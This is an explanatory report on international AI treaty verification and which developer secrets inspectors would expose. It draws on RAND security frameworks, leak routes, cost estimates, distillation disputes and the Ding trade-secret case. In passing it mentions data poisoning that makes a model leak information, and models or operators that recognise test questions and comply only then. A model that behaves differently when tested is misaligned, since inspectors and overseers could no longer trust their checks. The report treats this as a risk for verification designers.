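# Which AI developer secrets treaty verification must touch and which it can avoid

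## What secrets do AI developers hold, and what would an inspector be checking?

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. An international agreement on artificial intelligence would bind states, but most of the activity it restricted would take place inside companies. A few developers, mainly in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, and they keep the details of their methods secret from one another. An inspector checking a developer's statements would work among information that competitors and foreign governments want.

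No such agreement is in force. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a dispatch from China's state news agency, Xinhua. Neither is an inspection regime. IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) reported that on 10 November the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, described the exchanges as technical-level conversations with nothing yet to announce.

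AI treaty verification exists only as a collection of designs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Seven would put inspectors on site, and three would rerun part of a developer's declared computations to check the declared results. One of the eight is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The paper presenting it, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges that the political will for the treaty is missing and lists leaks of sensitive information among its drawbacks. A later paper for the Safe AI Forum, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), says the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need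 more testing.

### From raw data to a product

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a study by Harack, Trager and colleagues from Oxford and other institutions, identifies data, algorithms and computing hardware as the three ingredients of an AI model. Secrets accumulate as a developer combines these ingredients, so it helps to follow one model through the process.

A developer starts by gathering text, computer code and images from the public web, from publishers who sell licences and, increasingly, from other AI models. Staff remove duplicates and junk, then decide how much of each source the model will see and in what order. They choose, for instance, how much mathematics to include relative to casual conversation, and whether to hold the best material back until late in training. These choices make up the data mixture. Rivals can download many of the same web pages, but they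 do not know the proportions.

Engineers also choose the network's architecture, including its number of layers and how computation passes through them. They then set the hyperparameters, which govern how the model learns but are not part of the model itself. Two examples are the learning rate, which controls the size of the correction the model receives at each step, and the batch size, which is the amount of material it processes between corrections. Developers usually find good values by running many smaller experiments first, so the final list takes a great deal of computing to produce, even though it may fit on a page.

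Pretraining comes next and is the longest and most expensive single run in the traditional process. The network starts with random numbers. It receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), then a program measures the error and adjusts the network's numbers to reduce it. This happens over trillions of tokens. No single chip could do it in a useful time, so the training code divides the work among thousands of chips, keeps them synchronized and recovers when some fail. In 2025 Harack and colleagues put the requirement for the largest models at tens of thousands of leading chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer has to reserve that capacity well ahead. The compute schedule is its plan of when, where and on how many chips it will train. A competitor who read it could estimate the size of the next model and guess at its release date.

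All this produces a file of numbers called the weights. A modern model has hundreds of billions to trillions of them, according to Scher and colleagues. Engineers cannot look through the file and explain why the model gives a particular answer, but anyone who has the weights, including a thief, can run the model without understanding them.

A freshly pretrained model continues text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer trains it further on examples of good answers and by rewarding successful attempts at tasks such as programming. Capability gains come increasingly from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's edition of an international scientific assessment. Post-training produces a second data mixture, a second set of hyperparameters, more code and changed weights, all of which an inspector who looked only at pretraining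 would miss. These all fall under the same six kinds of secret (weights, data mixture, architecture, hyperparameters, training code and compute schedule). Data mixture, hyperparameters and training code together are often called the training recipe.

Finally, the developer deploys the model by copying its weights onto servers, where the model answers customers' requests. Running a finished model is called inference. The weights, which change throughout training, stay fixed during inference. To produce a token, the computer makes one forward pass through the network. Training also requires a backward pass to work out the corrections, which takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass. A single answer takes little computation compared with a training run, but serving millions of users takes a lot, and models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer have moved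 more of the total computing to inference.

Most chips that run AI models can also train them, as MIRI's *Summary* of its technical work on verification points out. So if a developer says its data centre only serves customers, an inspector can't verify that by counting the chips.

### Three families of claim

In Harack and colleagues' scheme, rules on AI could address how developers create models, how the models behave and who controls their use. The claims a company might have to support fall into much the same categories.

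Some of an inspector's checks would concern training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. A thousand chips that each completed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would reach the upper limit in about 29 days. By the drafters' own figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so both would have been illegal to train. The drafters also admit that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and that better algorithms and data keep raising what a developer can get from a fixed amount of compute. The limit is attractive because it is a number, but a model's training compute depends on its architecture and the quantity of its training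 data, so even this simple check leads an inspector towards things the developer keeps secret.

A capability claim concerns what the model can do. A developer may claim that a model lacks some dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon, or only that the model produced a certain result in an agreed test for that ability. A developer can prove that a model has an ability by demonstrating it once, but, as Harack and colleagues explain, proving that it lacks one may take a large body of evidence of several kinds. The claim about a test is narrower and easier to support. The inspector still needs assurance that the developer tested the model it actually uses, since a cheat could submit a weaker one, and checking this involves the weights.

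In a deployment claim, a company states that it runs only approved models and runs them under agreed safeguards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, and elsewhere, suggests that an agreement could often express these safeguards as requirements on what goes into a model and what comes out, such as a filter on certain requests or an automatic check on answers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that developers increasingly spread safeguards over training, deployment and monitoring after release, so one claim could cover several different systems. An inspector who tested only the public product would learn nothing about models that a company or government runs privately, and a dishonest operator might recognise the test questions and comply only when answering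 them. Checking records of real use would involve the prompts of customers, who have secrets of their own.

The working paper by Baker and colleagues lists other possible rules, including halts on developing a particular model, limits on military models and duties to share a model with other countries. Checking compliance with these rules involves much of the same work. Someone must first establish which models, data and code a developer used, and can then run the tests the rule requires.

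These verification methods are meant for activity on the scale of thousands of advanced chips running for months, and they lose precision below that. For instance, an inspectorate might confirm that 90% of a frontier model's training data met a rule, but not that all of it did. A developer can also comply fully with a badly chosen rule, so proving that a model stayed under a compute limit does not prove that the model is safe.

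### Declared and undeclared activity

Verification starts from declarations, the formal statements that a developer makes to the inspectorate. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to check both that the declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses.

An inspector would have to check separately whether a declaration is accurate and whether what it describes complies with the treaty. A company might declare a training run that never took place in order to cover for another. A developer might accurately list training data that includes prohibited biological sequences and hope that nobody notices. A company might also do undeclared work in a data centre known to the inspectorate, or somebody might operate a data centre that the inspectorate doesn't know about.

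A sensible cheat would take whichever of these routes was least likely to be detected, so a regime is only about as strong as its weakest part. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first. As violations need less computing, the sites get smaller and begin to look like ordinary buildings. Public information is limited even for large sites. The research group Epoch AI had used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it was looking only for large facilities. Excellent inspections at declared companies would not make up for failing to find hidden data centres.

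The search for hidden sites, however, requires little from an honest developer, because it relies on satellite images, electricity use, chip sales records and informants. Verification conflicts with commercial secrecy mostly when an inspector arrives to check what a company has declared. The two tasks overlap when an operator has to show that a known data centre did no unlisted work. The operator must then account for what the chips were doing, which touches the compute schedule. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a technical way to do this: the inspectorate records a short digital fingerprint of all traffic into and out of the data centre, and the operator later shows that its declared work matches the record. The proposal does not address hidden data centres or whether the declared work was allowed.

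A declaration of chip ownership would state who has how many chips and where, which is fairly harmless to disclose. Declarations about how the chips are used would be more sensitive. Baker and colleagues would have them include the weights, the training data, data from customers' use, the training code, intermediate results and information about how heavily the hardware was working. By "code" they mean chiefly the algorithms used in training, including the architecture and the hyperparameters. Together, these items cover or touch all six kinds of secret.

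Under this scheme, declaring a sensitive item would mean passing it through technology that tests it without letting anyone, including officials, read it. From here on, this report uses "declaration" more narrowly, to mean a statement such as a figure or a description, and treats files that go into a machine for testing as a separate category.

### The tension between transparency and security

Information that proves compliance can also harm the party that provides it. Harack and colleagues treat this as the central political difficulty for some agreements, and give the Biological Weapons Convention as an example. The convention bans an entire class of weapon but has no formal verification system. One of the main reasons is that offensive and defensive work look so alike that inspectors would have had to gather information about the civilian biotechnology industry, potentially including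 its trade secrets. Another reason is that the great powers doubted that a hidden violation would seriously threaten them, and few people would share that doubt about advanced AI.

A visitor to a chemical plant can learn a lot by looking around. *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) observes that, without special tools, a person standing next to a computer learns essentially nothing about what it is computing. To check some claims, those tools need access to the data and code themselves, which contain the secrets.

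On the other hand, engineers can design a tool to answer one question and release nothing else. The severity of the conflict between verification and secrecy depends heavily on how much irrelevant information is revealed along with the relevant part. In principle, a method that demonstrated compliance and revealed nothing more would remove the conflict, but no existing method does this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the design problem as a competition between sufficient evidence for the inspector and confidentiality for the company and its government. If an inspector secretly passed a training recipe to even one rival, the developer would lose most of what it was trying to protect.

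### Four levels of exposure

Since some exposure is unavoidable, the useful question about any check is how far it opens each secret. There are four possibilities.

| Level of exposure | What reaches the inspectorate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not touched | Nothing | The learning rate, when the only question is how many chips a site holds |
| Declared as a number or description | A statement that the inspector can then check | "This model took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train" |
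| Read only by an approved machine | A brief result, such as pass or fail | A test program runs on the weights inside a secured computer |
| Seen by a person | The content itself | An inspector reads part of the training code |

A secret's level depends on the claim being checked. An inspector could count chips without touching the weights, but a capability test might require loading them into a machine. So a developer that objects to "access to the weights" may be objecting to something a given agreement would never require.

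A step further down the table is also not always riskier for the developer than the one before. People who read a declared number may be able to infer other things from it, while a machine may process an entire file and output a single word. The safety of this depends on the machine, which both sides would have to trust. One option is a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that the developer and inspector have both checked and physically secured, so that a lot of information can enter but very little can leave. Another is to use security features built into the AI chips, though Baker and colleagues see reasons to think attackers could break the current versions.

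A human inspector can follow up on something unexpected, while a fixed test program runs only the checks its designers thought of in advance. Baker and colleagues allow for people to direct repeated rounds of testing through the protected machines, but warn that this makes confidentiality harder to maintain. Letting inspectors read material directly is riskier still, because a company can erase a computer after an inspection but cannot erase what an inspector remembers.

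## Why does it matter whether a secret is an idea or a file?

Guards can search a departing inspector for disks and notebooks and check how much data left the building over the network, but they can't check what the inspector remembers. Some of a developer's secrets are far too big to memorise and others are easy to remember, so the same visit can expose some secrets but not others.

RAND has studied both kinds of secret. In 2024 it published a framework for protecting model weights from theft, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended it to techniques and know-how. The paper covers thieves and spies rather than inspectors, but much of its analysis also applies to inspectors, who could leak an idea in the same ways an employee could.

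### What counts as an insight

The RAND report defines an algorithmic insight as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, for example by making it cheaper to train or easier to deploy. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and computing hardware. It also excludes public knowledge such as backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a network during training, unless a company has built that knowledge into something proprietary.

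The authors divide insights into three categories by the stage at which a developer uses them:

- Pretraining and training-time insights include new architectures, training algorithms, ways of cleaning and selecting data, and scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more data and compute.
- Post-training insights include methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to steer the model. These methods are often cheap, so a small team could apply one to a model that anyone can download.
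- Inference and deployment insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or better at answering, for instance by storing its weights at lower numerical precision.

Of the six kinds of secret, architecture, hyperparameters and the choices behind a data mixture are mostly insights. Training code is a file with insights in it. The compute schedule falls outside RAND's definition of an insight, but a person can still memorize it because it can be as simple as a date and a number of chips.

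Four properties affect how hard an insight is to protect: size, access, medium and observability. Size ranges from a prompt format, which takes a few sentences to explain, to a complete training pipeline, which may need tens of thousands of lines of code. Access is the number of people who need the insight to do their jobs, and each inspector who sees it adds to that number. Medium is where the insight is kept, such as a code repository, a slide deck or a researcher's head. Observability is how much an outsider can work out from the product. For example, a model's speed and answers give hints about its architecture.

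How much a rival would want the insight also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how well the insight works on other models and hardware. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before others discover it or something better replaces it, which may be weeks or years.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most large language models, which is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, Amodei spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was asking for government help against espionage, and the dollar figure is a round number, but his description of how small these secrets are agrees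 with RAND's.

### How insights leak

The RAND team consulted 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed remotely. The team also held eight individual interviews. Participants judged how feasible each method of theft would be for attackers at five levels of capability. The weakest attacker is roughly one person with some security skills, a few days and $1,000. The strongest is a state operation with about 1,000 specialists, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion.

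The resulting catalogue has 44 methods of attack, of which 38 come from the earlier work on weights. The six additions are surveillance from outside a building, surveillance devices inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, drawing out secrets in conversation, former employees, and poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks information. Most of these involve watching, listening or talking, which would be impractical ways to steal a file of a trillion numbers.

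Participants rated attacks that exploit people and poor procedures as highly feasible at all five levels. Even the $1,000 attacker could exploit a former employee or an exposed password. These ratings are judgements rather than counts of real leaks, and they come mainly from security specialists (only one participant's listed expertise was AI research), but we need little evidence to accept that people can repeat what they know.

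In what intelligence officers call elicitation, a spy asks friendly technical questions and a researcher answers without noticing which details are sensitive. An honest treaty inspector could draw out secrets the same way. If a declared figure looks odd, the inspector ought to ask why, and the engineer's truthful explanation may itself be a secret.

### Two terabytes and one sentence

Suppose a model's weights consist of one trillion numbers, called parameters, and each takes up two bytes. The file is then 2 terabytes (2 × 10^12 bytes), or 1.6 × 10^13 bits at eight bits to a byte. A connection that carries 100 megabits (10^8 bits) a second needs 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to move the file.

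Real files can be smaller for a given number of parameters because developers compress the weights. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026) gives the size of its published weights as 1.56 terabytes. That is about four and a half bits per parameter, and the file would take around 35 hours to transfer over the same connection.

A hundred megabits a second is slow for a data centre, though. At 10 gigabits a second, the 2-terabyte file could be copied out in under half an hour. So the size of the weights protects them only if somebody limits how fast data can leave.

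*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a limit. It is a preliminary draft from a nonprofit task force that wants AI developers to be able to withstand the most capable state attackers by 2028 or 2029. It would confine the most sensitive weights to isolated parts of the network and use hardware to cap the data flowing out. Developers would set the cap based on the model's size and the threat they expect. At 1 megabit a second, for example, the 2-terabyte file would take about 185 days to transfer out. The draft assumes that a model is much larger than the results that have to cross the boundary, and calls for other controls where it isn't.

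In the early 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage explains why a cap need not stop work. Almost nobody who uses a model, including the company's own researchers, needs direct access to the weights. They need to send it questions and receive answers, which take up little space.

A bandwidth cap doesn't protect a short secret. A 200-character sentence describing a training trick contains about 1,600 bits, one ten-billionth the size of the weights file, and would cross the 1-megabit connection in less than two thousandths of a second. Any connection that can return a detailed test result can also carry that sentence, and an inspector who has read it can repeat it from memory.

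Searches, sealed rooms and data limits protect files. They also make it harder to take out documents that describe ideas, but once a person understands an idea, only that person's discretion protects it. A developer that wants stronger protection has to avoid showing the idea.

Whether a secret is an idea or a file affects how to plan a visit. RAND's measures for developers include clear desks in sensitive research areas and privacy filters on screens that visitors might see. Inspectors could also avoid the research floor altogether. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests limiting data-centre inspections to randomly chosen chips or racks, to check whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring equipment. An inspector doing this would see a lot of hardware but almost nothing of the training recipe.

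It is also harder to prove that an idea has leaked. An owner who finds a stolen weights file can compare it with the original, but a rival that uses the same training trick may have discovered it independently. RAND recommends that developers at the higher security levels mark each recipient's copy of a document so they can trace a leak to its source, but the mark is lost when someone explains the contents in their own words. A threat to punish leaks will deter people less if nobody can prove that a leak occurred.

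### Secrets in more than one form

Many secrets exist as both files and ideas. The table shows what an inspector with technical training could plausibly remember after seeing each one.

| Secret | Main forms | What a person could remember |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A very large file | Practically none of the numbers |
| Data mixture | Datasets, lists of sources, selection rules | Proportions and order, but not the data |
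| Architecture | Code, design documents, the weights file | The main design choices |
| Hyperparameters | Short configuration files, experiment records | The most important values |
| Training code | A large code base | Individual tricks, but not the whole program |
| Compute schedule | Plans, contracts, booking records | Dates, sites and numbers of chips |

Access to weights can also reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. A weights file arranges its numbers in blocks, and the dimensions of those blocks show how many layers the network has and how wide they are. Running the model also requires software that implements its architecture. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the published weights, names two main components of the design, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals.

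A developer that lets an approved machine run its weights also lets the machine process its architecture, without any person seeing it. If an inspector could open the file, access to the weights would also reveal much of the architecture, but the file would not list the learning rate or the sources of the training data.

A training recipe is harder to contain because it can exist at the same time as code, as internal documents and as knowledge in its developers' heads. A thief could copy the code, steal a document or get an engineer to talk. For this reason, RAND decided against matching particular protections to particular types of insight. Any rule about the recipe has to cover all its forms, because an agreement that barred inspectors from reading the code but let them question the engineers who wrote it without limits could expose much of the same information.

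Training code falls between an idea and a file. Nobody could memorise tens of thousands of lines in an afternoon, and a rival without the code would need a lot of engineering to rebuild it. But a skilled reader may spot the few lines that give the developer its advantage. Records of failed experiments are also useful to a rival, since they show which expensive attempts to skip.

### Security levels and foreign inspectors

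RAND defines five security levels for weights and five for insights, each matched to one of five levels of attacker. The insight levels add to the protections for weights, but a company can choose different levels for the two. It might protect its weights at level 4, against most state operations, and its insights only at level 2, against opportunistic professionals.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented company that has found a cheaper way to train models. A researcher on the data team needs to know how well the method works with different kinds of training data. At level 1, any employee who can log in can read the whole recipe. At level 2, the team that owns the recipe shares only a summary that answers her question. At level 3, a formal system governs this sharing, with separate compartments, special nondisclosure agreements and a log of the transfer.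 At level 4, two people must approve the request and separate encryption keys protect each compartment. By level 5, the teams work in separate buildings and she doesn't know who works on the recipe.

The summary is a useful model for inspections because it answers a question without revealing the recipe. But the researcher can generally trust her colleagues, whereas an inspector must allow that the company may be lying. A summary would be of little use in verification unless the inspector could check it against something, such as the result of a test that an approved machine had run on the original files.

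Level 5 also conflicts with international inspection. It restricts access to people cleared under a single national system and rules out routine sharing with foreign governments or foreign staff. An inspector from a rival country would need an exception to see those insights. So a treaty that required human inspectors to read training recipes would force the most secure developers to weaken their protection.

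The standard drafted by Thiergart and colleagues sorts staff into five tiers by their access to protected models and critical infrastructure. Staff in the lowest tier sign an ordinary nondisclosure agreement and accept monitoring. Those in the third must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those in the fourth must give notice of travel. The fifth tier is for people entrusted with the weights. Only they may enter protected areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. They are also the only staff who face restrictions on later employment.

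If a treaty applied these rules, inspectors would be escorted and everything they did would be logged. An escort can stop an inspector from plugging in a device or entering the wrong room, but not from learning something from a screen. The draft restricts later employment only for people who have had custody of the weights, so an inspectorate that wanted to protect ideas would need to extend those restrictions to anyone who had seen a recipe.

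### The inspector's next job

Judging whether a training recipe matches a declaration takes roughly the skills that a developer would pay for. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 article by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, compares the salaries. Inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine learning engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Even the best-paid inspector could nearly quadruple their salary by taking the lowest-paid of those engineering jobs.

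The OPCW also limits its staff to seven years' service, and the article attributes a loss of expertise to this limit. An AI inspectorate that copied it would regularly send people with recent knowledge of several companies' methods into a job market where those companies' rivals would pay the most. A former inspector acting in good faith might steer a new employer away from an experiment that had failed elsewhere, without thinking of this as passing on a secret. RAND likewise notes that former employees may not realise that what they know is proprietary.

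Higher pay for inspectors would help, and so would a waiting period before they could join a developer. The length of the wait should depend on how long the secrets they had seen would stay valuable. According to research that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months among language models from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a trick that saves a fifth of training compute is equivalent to about two and a half months of ordinary progress in the field, and one that saves half is equivalent to eight months. A one-year wait would remove much of the value of many such tricks, though some insights stay valuable for years. It also wouldn't stop a former inspector from talking in the meantime. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would bind its agency to protect commercial secrets, but a breach of that duty would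 be as hard to prove as a breach of any other promise not to repeat an idea.

### Would the ideas leak anyway?

This worry may be misplaced, because an inspector who knows a technique adds little risk if a rival will soon learn it from a new recruit or a paper. Brundage notes that people move between AI companies all the time and bring secrets with them. Developers also publish some of their methods. When Brundage wrote, he put any company's lead in the main area of competition at no more than a few months. He suspects that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would cost too much, and would concentrate on protecting the weights.

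The argument works well for older techniques and for those that hundreds of employees already know. A company at RAND's level 1, where anyone with a login can read any recipe, has a weak case for claiming that a few inspectors would make a large difference. US laboratories also depend on researchers from abroad, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out, so the knowledge is not confined to citizens of one country.

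Inspectors could weaken a developer's control over its newest insights. A developer can delay publishing a technique until it has used it in its own products. It also chooses and vets its employees, and can limit each of them to a small part of the work. Other industries with export-controlled technology already restrict foreign staff this way, through formal plans that govern who may see what. A developer would have less control over inspectors, some of whom might come from the country it most wanted to keep the technique from.

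An engineer who changes jobs takes part of one developer's knowledge, but inspectors would also see inside other companies. An inspector who had read the recipes of five developers could compare them and see which methods worked best. An inspectorate could reduce this risk by assigning different people to different companies, but it would then need more of the specialists it already struggles to pay.

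## Which secrets would cost a developer most if they leaked?

A thief who copies a model's weights can use the model as soon as the file is on suitable chips, while someone who learns how the developer mixed its training data gets no working model but may build better ones for years. These losses are hard to compare. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate the damage from particular thefts, and they leave each company to judge which of its insights are sensitive. The ranking below therefore combines arguments and evidence from several sources, and some of its placings are much firmer than others.

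It uses four criteria:

- Immediate gain is what a recipient can do with the secret at once, without further research.
- Lasting gain is how much the secret improves the models that the recipient builds later.
- Replacement cost is what the recipient would have to spend to produce the same thing independently.
- Loss of value is how quickly the secret's shelf life runs out.

The first three mostly describe what the recipient gains, and the developer may lose more than that. If activists stole a model and posted its weights online, they would earn nothing, but the developer's customers could run the model without paying the developer. The ranking also depends on who gets the secret, because a rival company with plenty of chips, a state short of chips and a criminal group would each want different things.

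### Finished models and the means to build them

In its 2024 report on protecting weights, RAND called them the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation's work. It reasoned that weights are the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing, so a thief who takes the file gets the result of all that spending.

Two years later, in RAND's second report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues valued know-how more highly. They agreed that stolen weights give a thief an immediately usable capability. But a better training method can improve successive generations of models, and they considered some insights "more strategically valuable than any single model" in certain respects. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. An adversary who had obtained the technique before its inventors published it would have had no new model to run, but could have made every language model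 it trained afterwards easier to use.

A training recipe is useful only to someone with enough chips, data and engineers to carry it out, although a thief without them might sell it to someone who has them. The value of stolen know-how therefore varies more between recipients than the value of stolen weights does.

People in the field have also argued since 2024 that algorithmic secrets need strong protection now, while weights will need it most later. Today's weights will be out of date when the next model appears, but developers are already inventing the methods that much more capable models will use. Once a model can do a large part of AI research, a thief could run many copies of it as researchers and catch up quickly. This argument assumes that a few unpublished breakthroughs will decide who leads. If rivals tend to find the same methods within months, early secrecy protects less.

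In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short essay he describes as hastily written, Banerjee doubts that stolen weights are worth much money. A thief who offered the model to the public would have to compete with the original developer, which has more chips and lower costs per customer. Another state might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but he expects few buyers outside the countries already competing to build advanced AI. If open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only a couple of months behind, a buyer would be paying for a couple of months' advantage.

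He makes an exception for models the developer has not released, especially any that speed up AI research. Suppose a company's researchers work five times as fast with such a model. A state that stole the weights could give its own researchers the same help, while other competitors would have nothing comparable to buy or download.

Much of the disagreement about weights therefore depends on which weights the thief takes. A well-funded competitor would gain little from a model that has been on sale for six months, but an unreleased model could be worth more than any other secret the company has. A capability inspection might well involve an unreleased model, because governments would want to check dangerous models before release.

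### What it costs to do the work again

The cost of building a frontier model independently is a rough upper limit on what a rival should pay for a stolen one. According to *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (Tishler, 2026), OpenAI reportedly spent more than $2 billion developing GPT-5, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent about $6 million on training compute for its R1 model. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers development as a whole and the second covers only the additional computing for one model.

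Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a fuller account of DeepSeek's costs. The company reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, the model on which it built R1, excluding earlier research and trials of architectures, algorithms and data. Outside analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million, about ninety times the cost of that run. The hardware also did other work, so the difference isn't all research, but the cost of the final run still understates the value of a model's secrets. A thief who took the weights would avoid paying for the final run and everything before it, while one who took only the recipe would avoid many failed experiments but still have to pay for the final run.

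RAND cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, which means better methods make compute about three times as effective each year. Developers also increased the compute they used to train frontier models about fivefold a year. Together, these give a fifteenfold annual increase in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better methods.

Suppose a rival is six months behind in its methods and plans a $1 billion training run. At the average rate, six months of progress cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 1.7. A complete, up-to-date recipe would therefore let the rival get the same result for about $600 million, saving about $400 million. The recipe would also save money on the next run, but less, because the rival's own researchers would have discovered some of the methods by then. On a $1 billion run, a single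 trick that saved a tenth of the compute would be worth $100 million, so Amodei's "$100 million secrets" are plausible for the largest developers.

This calculation has several limitations. The rate describes progress across the whole field, and researchers published many of the methods behind it, including the transformer and the 2022 Chinchilla finding that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data they used. Everyone could adopt these methods, so they gave no company a lasting secret advantage. The data also end in 2023, and progress may be faster now. Finally, the measure omits techniques that give a model new abilities instead of making existing ones more efficient.

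It is also unclear how much of the progress came from a few large discoveries rather than many small improvements, and this affects how dangerous an inspection would be. If small improvements account for most of it, a complete recipe is very valuable but a glimpse of one configuration file is not. If a few unpublished discoveries matter most, an inspector who happened to see a page describing one of them could do serious damage.

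### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can obtain some of a model's abilities without stealing anything from the developer's computers. In distillation, a company sends a large number of questions to one model and trains another, usually weaker, model on the answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but doing it with a competitor's model is disputed.

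In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Each account averaged roughly 670 exchanges, which might not stand out from a busy programmer's usage. In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba. A US government advisory followed in September, and EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* that Anthropic had by then attributed distillation campaigns to seven laboratories. At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

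The accusers have a commercial interest, and some in China dispute the accusations. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the claims an attempt to hold back China's technology and said distillation is common across the industry. American companies do it too. Tishler reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

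The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much the accused companies' models improved. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. If an exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would produce 16 billion tokens, far fewer than the trillions that pretraining requires. A company would still need a capable model of its own to benefit. Anthropic nevertheless believes that competitors can acquire powerful abilities this way for a fraction of what they would cost to develop.

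Distillation lowers the value of stealing a released model's weights, because a rival can already pay to query the model and train on its answers to copy some of its abilities. A thief with the weights could still ask as many questions as its chips could handle, and the developer could neither see them nor close the account. The thief could also record the probability the model assigned to every possible next token, which carries more information than the finished answer. Distillation doesn't lower the value of an unreleased model's weights, because outsiders can't query the model.

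Developers can't rely on the law to stop distillation. Trade secret law in the United States generally allows a company to buy a rival's product and study how it works. But developers' terms of service forbid using their models to build competing ones, and Tishler points to an earlier case in which the defendants used a program to gather more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. An appeals court held that this could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. No published decision applies that reasoning to distillation.

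### What a stolen secret was worth in court

In the trial of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, a jury considered the value of AI trade secrets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material in 2022 and 2023 while pursuing work with technology companies in China. He took no model weights, but the pages covered the design of Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of chips to train a model, which is close to training code.

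Ding's lawyers argued that the material had little value by itself. In the opening statement, one of them compared it to a single piece of a complex puzzle and said the value came from the billions Google had invested in infrastructure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that a technical expert for the defence said the documents wouldn't let anyone replicate Google's technology and had minimal value to competitors. Prosecutors replied that the technology had taken Google more than a decade to develop.

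In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August but upheld the others. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) says the judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The judge then sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

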